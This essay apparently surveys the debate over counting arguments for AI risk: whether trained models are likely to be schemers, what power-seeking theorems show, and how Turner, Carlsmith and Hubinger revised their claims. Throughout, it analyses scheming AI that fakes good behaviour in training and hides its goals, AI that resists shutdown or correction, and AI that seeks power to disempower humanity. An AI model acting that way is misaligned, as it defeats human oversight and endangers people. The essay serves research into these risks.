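The critics also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the principle of indifference, which applies only to the variables that explain the others. If a "goal slot" explained an AI's behaviour, we could spread our belief evenly over its possible goals but not over its possible behaviours. The argument about schemers might then survive even though the one about overfitting fails.

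Belrose and Pope reply that a network learns many habits tied to particular situations, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behaviour. Even an explicit internal objective might not work like a human desire. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and uses a trained classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching harder might produce a plan in which staff clean the room forever and never operate, but they don't expect it to produce a plan to blackmail the hospital.

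The hospital example shows that an internal score needn't turn a system into a creative schemer. But Carlsmith's estimate covers only models that pursue goals coherently, so the objection is more about whether such models will exist than about what goals they would have. Carlsmith replied that people act on goals they represent explicitly, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York.

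Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. This is a fair objection to banning such reasoning completely. But the residents are already distinct, whereas someone has to decide how to divide up the possible goals before counting them.

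### Does one failed count discredit the others?

Belrose and Pope extend the parody to the hazy argument. They argue that there are also "lots of ways" to overfit, so by the same reasoning overfitting should have had a substantial probability.

Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence about neural networks. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and 100 Mexican ones, and we guess that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that he played golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. A guess based on numbers would have been wrong about his leisure, but this is little evidence about where he eats.

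To show that scheming is unlikely, critics would have to identify something that training favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same way on new data as in training arguably doesn't qualify, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity may not qualify either, since schemers may have very simple goals. This reply supports the hazy argument as a starting point for someone who knows little about training, but not the strict one. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count.

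Belrose and Pope also need such evidence, because they put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't make it that improbable. They do suggest that training favours short chains of reasoning, and functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer would need long chains of reasoning, and would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. These are the right kind of reasons, but the essay gives them only a few sentences, which is not enough to support such a low figure.

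Carlsmith also disputed the essay's claim to cover the main arguments for scheming, because his report contains two others that depend on the path training takes.

### Did people have to solve overfitting first?

One commenter replied that networks avoid overfitting today because researchers spent years learning how to train them. Early attempts presumably often went wrong, so someone without those techniques would have been right to expect trouble, and nobody has had the same practice at preventing scheming.

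The history matters because training methods have changed. When Belrose and Pope say that deep learning favours networks that generalise as people want, they are describing methods that people kept because they worked. Bad functions outnumbered good ones just as heavily before researchers found those methods, so the count can't explain why training now succeeds when it used to fail.

Researchers can correct a wrong goal. In CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. According to a later comment on the essay, moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned to go to the coin.

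Another commenter objected that the CoinRun agent wasn't capable of scheming. A system that understood its training could collect the coin wherever researchers put it, whatever its real goal, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal that goal. Researchers could correct the CoinRun agent because its mistake was visible, but they would need some other way to detect a schemer, such as examining its internal workings.

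### Counting settings instead of functions

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the parody's mistake is counting each function once. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different settings can compute the same function, so he argued that we should count settings, or programs, instead.

Suppose a computer with 1,000 bits of memory is trained on addition problems. Storing the training answers in a table takes 600 bits and leaves 400 free, some of which might determine its answers to new problems. That allows 2⁴⁰⁰ settings. A general rule for addition takes only 100 bits, and the other 900 can be anything because the program ignores them. That allows 2⁹⁰⁰ settings. Both programs fit the training data, but by this count the settings that add correctly on new problems outnumber the others by 2⁵⁰⁰ to one.

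Hubinger's point therefore answers the parody, but we can no longer assume that schemers are in the majority. Suppose a goal takes up 20 bits. A non-schemer's bits must specify one suitable goal, while a schemer's can be anything, so schemers have an advantage of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. But a schemer also needs to reason from its goal to the conclusion that it should score well in training. If this takes 30 bits that a non-schemer can leave free, non-schemers outnumber schemers by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one. If it takes only 10 bits, schemers outnumber non-schemers by the same ratio.

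One of Hubinger's critics argued that the additional reasoning a schemer needs constrains more parameters than its free choice of goal leaves open. Hubinger replied that any model has to get information about what scores well from somewhere, and that working it out from an arbitrary goal may take less space than storing it. Neither side has measured these quantities in a real network. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do the count properly. Turner wrote in a 2024 essay that a repaired argument would need to estimate the relevant volumes of that space.

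*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a method for part of this task. It estimates how much of parameter space behaves like a given trained network, such as the small language model Pythia 31M, weighting parameter settings roughly by how likely they are to be drawn at random before training. But a schemer and a non-schemer could behave identically on the texts used to compare networks.

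### What would repair the argument?

The critics reject the sampling premise, step 3 of the argument set out earlier. Belrose and Pope accept that most functions that fit the training data are bad, but show that training doesn't pick evenly among them. They also object to using the principle of indifference here, because not knowing how training picks a function doesn't justify assuming that it picks evenly.

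Hubinger repairs the argument by choosing a space in which step 3 is closer to the truth. Anyone using this version must prove step 2 again, by showing that schemers take up most of the relevant settings in that space, and must also show that training selects settings roughly in proportion to their share. Carlsmith instead weakens the conclusion. His hazy argument requires only that training doesn't strongly disfavour schemers, but it gives no particular probability, and evidence about training should take precedence over it.

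*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, resumed the dispute by arguing that the result of a count depends on which simplified description of an AI we choose. One commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities, unless we build in a lot of specific information to favour them. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", because it also counts the ways of describing an AI.

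The same commenter made up some figures to show how a count could still be useful. The odds that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Learning that it came from a pretrained model might raise the probability to about 20 per cent, and further training might raise it to about 50 per cent. The final probability then depends almost entirely on what training does, and the commenter agreed that figuring that out is most of the work.

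## Does the objection to counting schemers also defeat the other arguments?

Belrose and Pope aimed their objection at the counting argument for schemers, but most of it doesn't depend on scheming. They argue that training finds good functions even though bad ones vastly outnumber them, and that not knowing which functions training favors is no reason to treat them all as equally likely (the principle of indifference). They also attack the idea that networks have a "goal slot", but Belrose later explained that this part was a fallback, because anyone who rejects the principle of indifference should already reject the counting argument, whatever they think goals are.

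The objection therefore applies to any argument that needs the sampling premise and supports it only by appealing to ignorance, but not to arguments that work without the premise. The table shows how the objection affects the main arguments.

| Argument | What it counts | Does it need the sampling premise? | Does the objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most minds are alien to us | All possible minds | Yes | Yes |
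| High intelligence can go with almost any goal (orthogonality) | Nothing | No | No, but the claim predicts nothing by itself |
| Most goals would lead an AI to seek power | Utility or reward functions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with a stake in outcomes and a chance of near-absolute power will usually want it | Nothing | No | No, but the chance may never arise |
| Most small errors in a goal are disastrous | Goals close to human values | Only for the errors | Partly |
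| Most goals that fit training belong to schemers (strict version) | Goals that score well in training | Yes | Yes |
| There are many ways to end up a schemer (hazy version) | Roughly the same goals | A weak version of it | No, but good evidence about training outweighs it |

### Alien minds and orthogonality

The blogger Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, applies the objection to the picture of a vast space of minds. Gyges accepts the orthogonality thesis as roughly right and a sensible reason for caution, but thinks it is a mistake to treat the size of the space as a reason to expect a bad mind. Gyges quotes a warning that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. That may well be true, but nobody plans to generate a utility function at random. Developers get their data and objectives mostly from people, and each new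 system resembles earlier ones, so they are searching outwards from what they already have.

This is a good reason to expect humans to influence an AI's goals, but their influence doesn't make those goals good. Gyges concedes that some values concerning humans are bad for humans, and that developers could go badly wrong if they misjudge how large a step they have taken.

Gyges also claims that counting is the core of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for near-certain disaster. The evidence includes a passage that calls an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Those last words seem to take training out of the argument, which leaves little to support it except the number of possible preferences. But someone could write the same sentence because they think every known training method has the same flaw, and that would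 be a claim about training. Gyges shows that some of the wording relies on counting, but not that the institute has no other argument.

A literal count of all possible minds doesn't predict danger. According to *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a post on the same forums, most minds in the space "do nothing even remotely useful". Gyges compares a random draw to running a huge neural network without training it, which produces noise or nothing. Defenders will answer that we should count only highly intelligent minds, since those are the ones developers are trying to build. That is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on what developers select for, so we also have to ask what they select for besides intelligence.

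The objection does not affect orthogonality as a claim about possibility, because that claim does not rely on counting goals. Turning it into a forecast requires a further claim about training, and the objection applies to that further claim only if the only support for it is ignorance about which goals training will produce.

### Two uses of instrumental convergence

Some authors treat instrumental convergence as a claim about randomly drawn goals. Gallow is unusually open about this. He calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other desire, but he sets the concern aside and assumes that, without careful planning, an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires.

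One commenter thought that this left out the best criticism, which is that the notions of a "randomly selected goal" and of "most goals" are "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst". The commenter considered this decisive against arguments from instrumental convergence. "Arbitrary" is the better charge, because with finitely many outcomes there are many coherent weightings, but nothing about AI singles one out.

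Gallow asked another critic of his model which weighting, if not his, we should use to understand the claim that an AI's desires are *likely* to favour seeking power. He had picked the most natural one he could find, to be charitable to the thesis. It is fair to ask this of people who defend the thesis, since they are making the claim about likelihood, but someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken doesn't need to answer.

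The objection also makes Gallow's results somewhat less reassuring. He found that random desires create no general bias towards gaining resources. If real AI systems don't have random desires, we can learn little about them from this finding either. For example, an AI trained to run a business may well want money.

The other use of instrumental convergence doesn't assume that an AI's goal is drawn from the set of possible goals. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power applies to nearly any agent that cares which outcome occurs, wherever its goal came from, so it doesn't matter how rare such goals are. To reject this argument, critics have to deny that trained systems will pursue goals coherently enough for the result to apply, or that one will ever have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

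Some people try to avoid assumptions about goals by counting plans instead. Perhaps most of the plans that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as copying a human brain into a computer, would also kill a lot of people. But an AI needn't choose among plans at random. If 999 out of 1,000 workable plans are harmful, an AI that rejects harmful plans will either find the remaining one or fail. The scarcity of safe plans makes safety harder to achieve, but whether the AI makes the extra effort depends on what it wants. So the argument from counting plans also needs a premise about how the AI samples them.

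### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad explains in detail how far the theorems about power are from showing that AI will take over. He criticizes an argument by Carlsmith, which starts by claiming that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI that pursues goals, and will have strong incentives to do so. It then claims that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying, that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and that this will end in the complete and catastrophic disempowerment of humanity. Defenders of the argument often use instrumental convergence to support the claims about difficulty and power-seeking.

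Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that can all pass for instrumental convergence:

- *Goal Realization.* Some things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

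Carlsmith's argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In his formal statement, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and treats Goal Pursuit as following from it. Thorstad denies that it follows, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to infer. Most people sometimes pursue money, few rob banks, and very few want to rule the world. He thinks people don't want to rule the world partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

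Gallow, who also separates what is useful from what is worth pursuing, adds that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power means the ability to achieve your ends at no cost, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Some people had told him that a superintelligence would face much lower costs in getting resources and technology, and so would be more willing to pursue them. He replied that this assumes something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. That is only half right, because an agent's chance of failing depends on its abilities, even though how much it minds failing depends on its desires.

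Defenders of the argument have two good replies to Thorstad. First, his bank example works because he has scruples, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would have them. Second, Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, which is much weaker than a claim about a wide range of agents. Suppose 1 per cent of systems would try to take over, and developers deploy 100 systems that acquired their goals independently. The probability that at least one would try is then about 63 per cent. But if the 100 systems are copies of a single model, they presumably share its goals, and the probability is only 1 per cent.

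The 2024 paper also raises five objections to the theorems themselves:

- *Premise shifting.* The theorems mostly show that agents will keep their options open or avoid shutdown. An agent might do either in order to save the whales. Defenders can reply that shutdown is how people would correct a system whose goal turned out to be bad, so resistance to it matters whatever the goal is. Thorstad agrees that it matters, but he thinks it explains why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, and doesn't show that any AI would try.
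- *The wise fool.* The models describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet they use simple forms of reinforcement learning, which capture only part of how even humans think. This is one of the weaker objections. Turner and colleagues use the mathematics of reinforcement learning to describe an agent's options and rewards, and the agent could reach its policy by any kind of reasoning, however sophisticated.
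- *Designer neutrality.* The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the AI. Thorstad thinks they therefore show at most that designers should apply some judgement. Krakovna and Kramar partly met this objection by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training, but they still assumed an even draw from those.
- *Threat durability.* A threat that has an easy technical fix isn't much of a threat.
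- *Amorality.* The theorems consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. As Dung argued about superintelligence, though, a system can understand morality without caring about it.

Designer neutrality is essentially the objection to counting schemers, applied to reward functions. Thorstad developed designer neutrality and the point about durability further in his 2026 paper.

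### Dreamland

The 2026 paper starts with Turner and colleagues' small world, where the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem about actions favours going to Dreamland. The result also reverses in the simpler version with three end states, shutdown, A and B. There, avoiding shutdown was best under two-thirds of the rearrangements of the agent's rewards. If we replace shutdown with a Dreamland of 98 harmless end states, there are 100 end states in total, and going to Dreamland is best under 98 per cent of the rearrangements,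 as long as all the rewards are different.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. In that case, we can easily remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means giving up the method of counting states. If a thousand harmless states count as one, we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

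Defenders can give a reason for taking the latter option. Hardly anything that people train AI to do depends on which sheep-counting state the AI is in, while the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter for the tasks people train AI to do, such as how many patients recover or how much money a company makes. That justifies merging only the states in Dreamland. But it relies on knowing what AI systems are for, so the conclusion is no longer about most reward functions.

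Dreamland also makes no difference to an argument that starts from a particular goal. An AI that wants to cure malaria will avoid Dreamland for the same reason that it avoids shutdown, provided that it can do more about malaria elsewhere and doesn't care about obeying orders. Adding harmless states would tempt only the kind of agent that the theorem counts, whose values are assigned to states more or less at random, and nobody is trying to build an agent like that.

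### Could the agent easily have had other values?

The 2026 paper also gives an example to support Thorstad's complaint that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how it will act. He imagines an agent in Turner and colleagues' eight-state world that values shutdown at 3, the starting point at 0, the three states in the left-hand room at 0, 2 and 2, and the three in the right-hand room at 0, 1 and 1. This agent shuts down. If we swap the 3 with the last 1, the agent goes to the right-hand room if it is patient enough. If we swap the 3 with the first 2 instead, a patient agent goes left. Only one rearrangement in eight gives shutdown the 3.

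Thorstad suggests that the count is meant to show that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it a rearranged version of its values, and most of those versions favour staying on. He doubts that this is true of intelligent agents that learn their values in reasonable conditions. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Other parents and another upbringing would have changed him in many ways, but they could not easily have swapped those two values.

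Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, even though it raises the share of rearrangements in which some crime has the highest value. If blackmailing the old lady is worth −150 to him and murdering her −500, that share is three-quarters, up from half when robbery was the only crime on the list.

One reply is that the count describes an observer's ignorance, not the agent's luck. But nobody is that ignorant about a real AI system, because its developers chose what to reward and can watch how it behaves.

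A better reply is that some rearrangements may be easy to reach. A misplaced minus sign in a reward function would reverse every preference at once, although no ordinary change in upbringing would do that to a person. How close two sets of values are depends on the training process, so we can't infer it from the number of swaps between them. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't model this process. But he also claims that a superintelligence with far from perfect training data could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Like the claim he is criticising, this is a claim about training and needs evidence. Even if it is true, the AI may not act on that conclusion.

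### Undirected errors

The objection that developers aim at human values is weaker against the argument about small errors, because that argument is about how they miss. If a locksmith's file slips while she is cutting a key, her skill explains why the key is nearly right but may not explain which way the file slipped. The argument therefore requires only that errors be undirected, meaning that training doesn't favour harmless errors over harmful ones. It doesn't require goals to be random.

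That is still a sampling premise, though a much smaller one, and it can fail. The locksmith will probably try the key before she hands it over. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten possible small errors are disastrous. If errors are undirected, any given error has a 90 per cent chance of being disastrous. If testing catches 99 per cent of the disastrous errors and none of the harmless ones, only about 8 per cent of the remaining errors are disastrous. But if the disastrous errors show up only in extreme outcomes that nobody can test, testing will catch very few of them, and the figure will stay close to 90 per cent.

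*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that even an AI that kept us around would change us in ways we would hate, much as people turned wolves into dogs, because we wouldn't be "its favorite things, among all things it could create". Gyges thinks that arguments like this are still counting arguments, except that they count ways for things to go wrong, and replies that the number of bad possibilities matters only if we are sampling objectives at random.

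That reply is too quick. The book compares things the AI could make, and the AI would choose its favourite rather than draw one at random. If it wants something roughly like human company, some other creature could easily suit it better than we do, just as dogs suit most people better than wolves. This argument doesn't require a random goal, only one with no particular concern for the people who already exist. Gyges would have a stronger case arguing that training can instil that concern.

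### Is it better to count weightings?

In the 2026 exchange about *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the commenter tried to defend the counting argument by claiming that almost every weighting gives friendly goals very little weight. The post's author rightly called this another count, because "almost every" requires a weighting over weightings. Hossenfelder pointed out the same regress in arguments about naturalness.

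The commenter then asked what we should believe instead, and whether we should give even odds that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime catgirls. If not, the commenter argued, counting possible goals seems to explain why. If an ideal agent's goal came from a random string of bits, with shorter strings more likely, the commenter would bet at 999,999 to 1 that the agent wouldn't want catgirls. The author answered that deep ignorance doesn't justify even odds, and perhaps doesn't justify any number. In the author's view, we can be confident that a superintelligence won't build catgirls because we know something about the companies that build AI, whose finances and culture select against such a goal.

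The commenter didn't accept that ignorance could leave us without a probability, and gave the example of a bet offered to you in a separate reality that AI can't affect. You would receive a billion dollars if humanity survives superintelligence and pay one cent if it doesn't. The commenter argued that you would surely take the bet, and that this implies a probability. The implied probability isn't very informative, though. If you care only about the average payoff, taking the bet commits you only to thinking that the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion. The author admitted to having some implied probabilities of this kind, but would be reluctant to bet at anything near even odds.

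The commenter's most concrete proposal was to consider every way of setting the parameters of a language model with a quadrillion layers. Some fraction of the settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The author called this a more reasonable place to start, but thought that the same argument would fail in biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, because most would produce blobs of brain or something similar. By the commenter's reasoning, we should be amazed that mice have legs, but it isn't very hard to create a selection process that keeps producing legs.

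Nobody has done this count for genomes or networks. Even if both guesses are correct, the example shows only that a selection process *can* find what it selects for when that is a tiny share of the possibilities. The author doesn't claim to know how hard it would be to create a process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us.

Even if only a tiny share of possible networks are friendly, it takes surprisingly little information to single one out. The commenter made up odds of 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent network would be friendly. Each bit of well-aimed information can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so about 33,000 bits would be enough, which is roughly what a computer uses to store two pages of plain text. Developers train language models on vastly more text than that, and most of it comes from people. The commenter is right that friendliness requires a lot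 of specific information, but training supplies a lot of it. It may not be the right information, though, because a model could use all of it to learn how people think and what they want without acquiring a friendly goal.

The commenter ended by comparing counting arguments to noticing that a mole is growing. A growing mole is more worrying than one that isn't, and a doctor should examine it, but the doctor's findings will matter far more than the first impression. The author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, and suggested that Belrose and Pope might disagree. In the author's view, how much weight the arguments deserve depends on how closely they reflect the way developers train these systems.

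## Which authors have revised their claims about most goals?

Alexander Turner has most clearly changed his mind. He led the work on the power-seeking theorems and later decided that they provide little information about the systems developers actually train. Carlsmith and Hubinger have changed their wording more than their conclusions, and Yudkowsky and Soares still argue from what most possible goals are like.

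### From random goals to "most reward functions"

Turner first used random goals as a safety measure. He wanted to stop a robot from causing damage that its instructions didn't mention, so his method penalised the robot for changing its ability to achieve some randomly generated goals. In one test, a robot could reach its target sooner by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good. The penalty favoured a slightly longer route around the box. This method doesn't need the sampling premise, because the random goals are used only to measure how much the robot's abilities change, and nobody expects the robot to have any of those goals.

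In September 2021, Turner said on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, that when he wrote the first paper in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why protecting the ability to achieve random goals would also protect the goals people care about. He said he started the work on power to find out why.

In his first theorems about power, Turner assumed that every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution. He wrote in a 2019 post that an optimal agent seemed unlikely to end up cooperating with humans, and that the theorems translated this hunch into mathematics. He also listed claims they didn't prove, including that power-seeking is hard to discourage. To explain why results about random goals should worry people who would never choose a goal at random, he imagined learning that typing random strings usually makes your computer blow up and kill you. You wouldn't then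 start typing your thesis, even though a thesis isn't a random string. Learning this would give you a good reason to find out what causes the explosions, but it wouldn't tell you how likely a thesis is to cause one.

By July 2021, Turner had dropped the assumption of independent rewards. In the abstract of the version published that year, Turner and colleagues write that in certain environments "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power". "Most" now meant a majority within every orbit, so the claim applied under many more beliefs about what the reward function might be. They also write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold.

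Turner went further on AXRP, saying that if an AI picks whichever outcome scores highest, only "a very small set of objective functions" would lead it to a non-catastrophic one, and that it is probably hard to get into that set. The paper's theorems don't show this, because they are about keeping options open and not about catastrophes. Turner gave it as a reason to doubt that developers should build systems that maximise an objective at all, and added that people aren't well described as doing so. He was already uneasy about the framework in 2021, but still thought that most objectives looked dangerous under it.

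### Why Turner gave up on optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a different problem in an online exchange with Turner, who claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong reasons to pursue things like survival and resources. Ngo agreed that this would probably happen if a highly intelligent agent that could already make long-term plans then acquired its goals from training on a random reward function. But real training starts with a network with random parameters, and Ngo thought that training such a network on a random reward function would probably get it stuck early on, so that it never formed anything like a goal.

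Ngo also thought it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. The arrangement of neurons that best served human reproduction would probably have us born with vast knowledge, but this doesn't help predict how people behave. The goals a system learns could also be very different from the reward functions a theorist can write down. For example, training might easily produce agents that follow rules but rarely ones that plan for outcomes.

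Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere. He argued that we can usually think of a better policy than dying, so a superintelligent agent could too. Ngo answered that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon from the one we care about. Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that had made Turner's own work much less useful.

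Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper partly corrected the first paper by replacing optimality with retargetability. When Turner announced it, he wrote that the mistake of treating reward as the thing a trained agent is trying to get was "super strongly" present in the first paper and present to a lesser extent in the second. He had also worried that sharing the new result would make the confusion worse. He has since added disclaimers to the first paper.

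Turner now describes reward as mainly controlling how strongly training adjusts a network after each attempt. The system may or may not end up pursuing whatever earned the reward. In CoinRun, for example, a theorem about optimal policies would describe an agent that goes to the coin wherever it is, but training didn't produce that agent.

Turner's strongest statement is in a 2024 essay responding to a draft of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In a footnote, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking because he believed that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. He traces part of the confusion to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes reinforcement learning this way.

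Turner withdrew the claim that these theorems are a guide to what training will produce. He stands by the proofs and says he is proud of the first paper. He also thinks the second paper is informative about agents that "care about things", such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. He now takes the theorems to be about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to make plans. This view avoids confusing goals with rewards, but a forecast about trained systems would still need the sampling premise.

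The 2024 essay is also narrower than its tone suggests. Turner claims that counting provides roughly no evidence that a system will become a schemer if developers only train it to predict text and then lightly adjust it using human feedback. He leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy. He still worried that people would turn AI systems into agents and assign them huge projects, that competition would push companies to automate their decisions, and that states would misuse AI. But he wrote that without the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets substantially", which is true only for people who had relied heavily on the argument. By September 2024, he was no longer pessimistic about technical alignment, and most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

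When Turner said he wished he had stopped the work sooner, another researcher disagreed, saying the formal results might help people design systems without incentives to seek power. The same researcher had often used the first paper to persuade machine learning researchers that the problem was real, because they took a conference paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay. But that benefit is doubtful if the paper persuaded them that trained systems will behave like optimal ones, which Turner no longer believes.

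### Carlsmith's two reports

One of Carlsmith's premises in 2021 was that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Someone might defend this by saying that there are more misaligned goals than aligned ones, but it could equally be true because developers can't check which goals a system has, however many of each there are.

In his 2023 report, Carlsmith writes that something close to the hazy counting argument accounts for "a substantial portion" of the probability he gives to scheming, and that it often underlies more specific arguments. So counting became more prominent in his work between 2021 and 2023, although he relied only on the hazy version. This isn't clearly a revision, because the 2021 report is about power-seeking in general and the 2023 report is about scheming.

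In his 2024 reply to Belrose and Pope, he conceded that the hazy argument would once have applied to overfitting. He also said that arguments about scheming had received far too little attention and that some might need debunking. He wrote that if they all turned out to be wrong, this would be "super good news" and would noticeably change his estimate of the overall risk, but he hadn't concluded that they were wrong.

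### Did Hubinger change his argument or explain it?

In the dispute over the overfitting parody, Hubinger said the counting arguments he likes "are and always have been" about parameter settings, not functions. Turner didn't believe him and pointed to the wording of an earlier talk.

In the talk, Hubinger compared kinds of AI model to religious figures. A "Christ" wants what its developers want because it has the same internal structure as they do. A "Martin Luther" finds out what they want by consulting something like a Bible, and a "Pascal" behaves well because it expects to benefit later. Hubinger introduced a "counting argument" based on how many models there are of each kind. He said there is "essentially only one" Christ, but several Luthers, because they can point to the Bible in different ways, and more Pascals than Luthers.

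Turner objected that this can't be a count of parameter settings. If a layer of a simple network has 10 neurons, we can reorder them in 3,628,800 ways, adjusting the connections to match, without changing what the network computes. Even a single "Christ" would therefore correspond to millions of settings. Hubinger had agreed that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count the settings, so Turner asked how he could have been counting them all along. Another critic asked why having more Pascals would matter unless Hubinger was treating individual models as about equally likely.

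Hubinger answered that he had been explaining an idea at a high level in a talk, and that he knew better than Turner what he had meant. The talk offers some support for this, since he introduces the count there as a first attempt at measuring simplicity, meaning how many bits it takes to pick out a model. One researcher who had commented on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay said that people who make such arguments nearly always talk about bits and complexity, which would make little sense if they were counting functions. But he also called the published arguments "very hand wavy" and acknowledged that some people might be reinterpreting their earlier reasoning.

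It seems fair to accept Hubinger's account of what he meant and still treat the published argument as revised. "Essentially only one" describes how many designs would fit, so readers and listeners could reasonably have thought he was counting designs. Turner's point about reordering doesn't by itself show that the conclusion was wrong, because reordering multiplies the settings for a Pascal of the same size just as much. More importantly, the argument in the talk gave schemers a majority almost immediately, whereas a count of settings could favour either side.

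Turner accepts that counting parameter settings is better than counting functions. His 2024 essay cites some evidence that the share of parameter space that computes a function is a good approximation to the probability that training finds it. He considers a version of the argument that counts short programs for an idealised computer even weaker than one that counts functions, because functions at least have something to do with neural networks.

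### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares have kept the argument. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that an AI could steer towards something other than what it was trained to steer towards because "there are many ways to perform well in training". They also argue that a chatbot's friendly words are weak evidence about its goals, since training repeatedly adjusts it until it sounds friendly. Many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, they say, and "most possible goals related to role-playing" would have terrible results if a very capable AI pursued them to the limit.

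The newer claim covers only goals that fit what we have already seen an AI do. This is a smaller set than in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, which made a claim about the vast majority of possible expected utility maximisers. Replying that developers don't choose goals blindly is therefore not enough to answer the newer claim.

One critic in an online discussion of the supplement replied that good evidence can pick out a small range of possibilities however many alternatives there are. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but if all biases were equally likely to begin with, we can now be more than 99 per cent sure that its chance of landing heads is between 55 and 65 per cent. The critic also noted that chatbots follow instructions in languages that hardly appear in the examples used to teach them to follow instructions, although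 many other ways of fitting those examples must exist.

The coin example is a good answer to anyone who argues only from the number of alternatives. But it works because coins with different biases tend to land differently, whereas a schemer may behave just like a friendly AI throughout training. Which one we get depends on what else training favours, such as simpler solutions, and we can't work that out from the phrase "many ways to perform well".

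Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the passage about role-playing on different grounds. They founded the AI company Mechanize and write that their critics accuse them of working towards the end of the world. They imagine a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain this, including a plan to poison everyone, and perhaps most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous. But we don't take the idea of a plot seriously without specific evidence of one.

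The example shows that a count of goals can't be the whole argument. But we trust the colleague partly because we know from long experience that people who share food seldom poison each other. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems powerful enough to get away with something similar. Barnett and colleagues do have some relevant evidence. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and that we rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. This is evidence against AI having goals that it would reveal in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence against it having goals that a schemer would hide.

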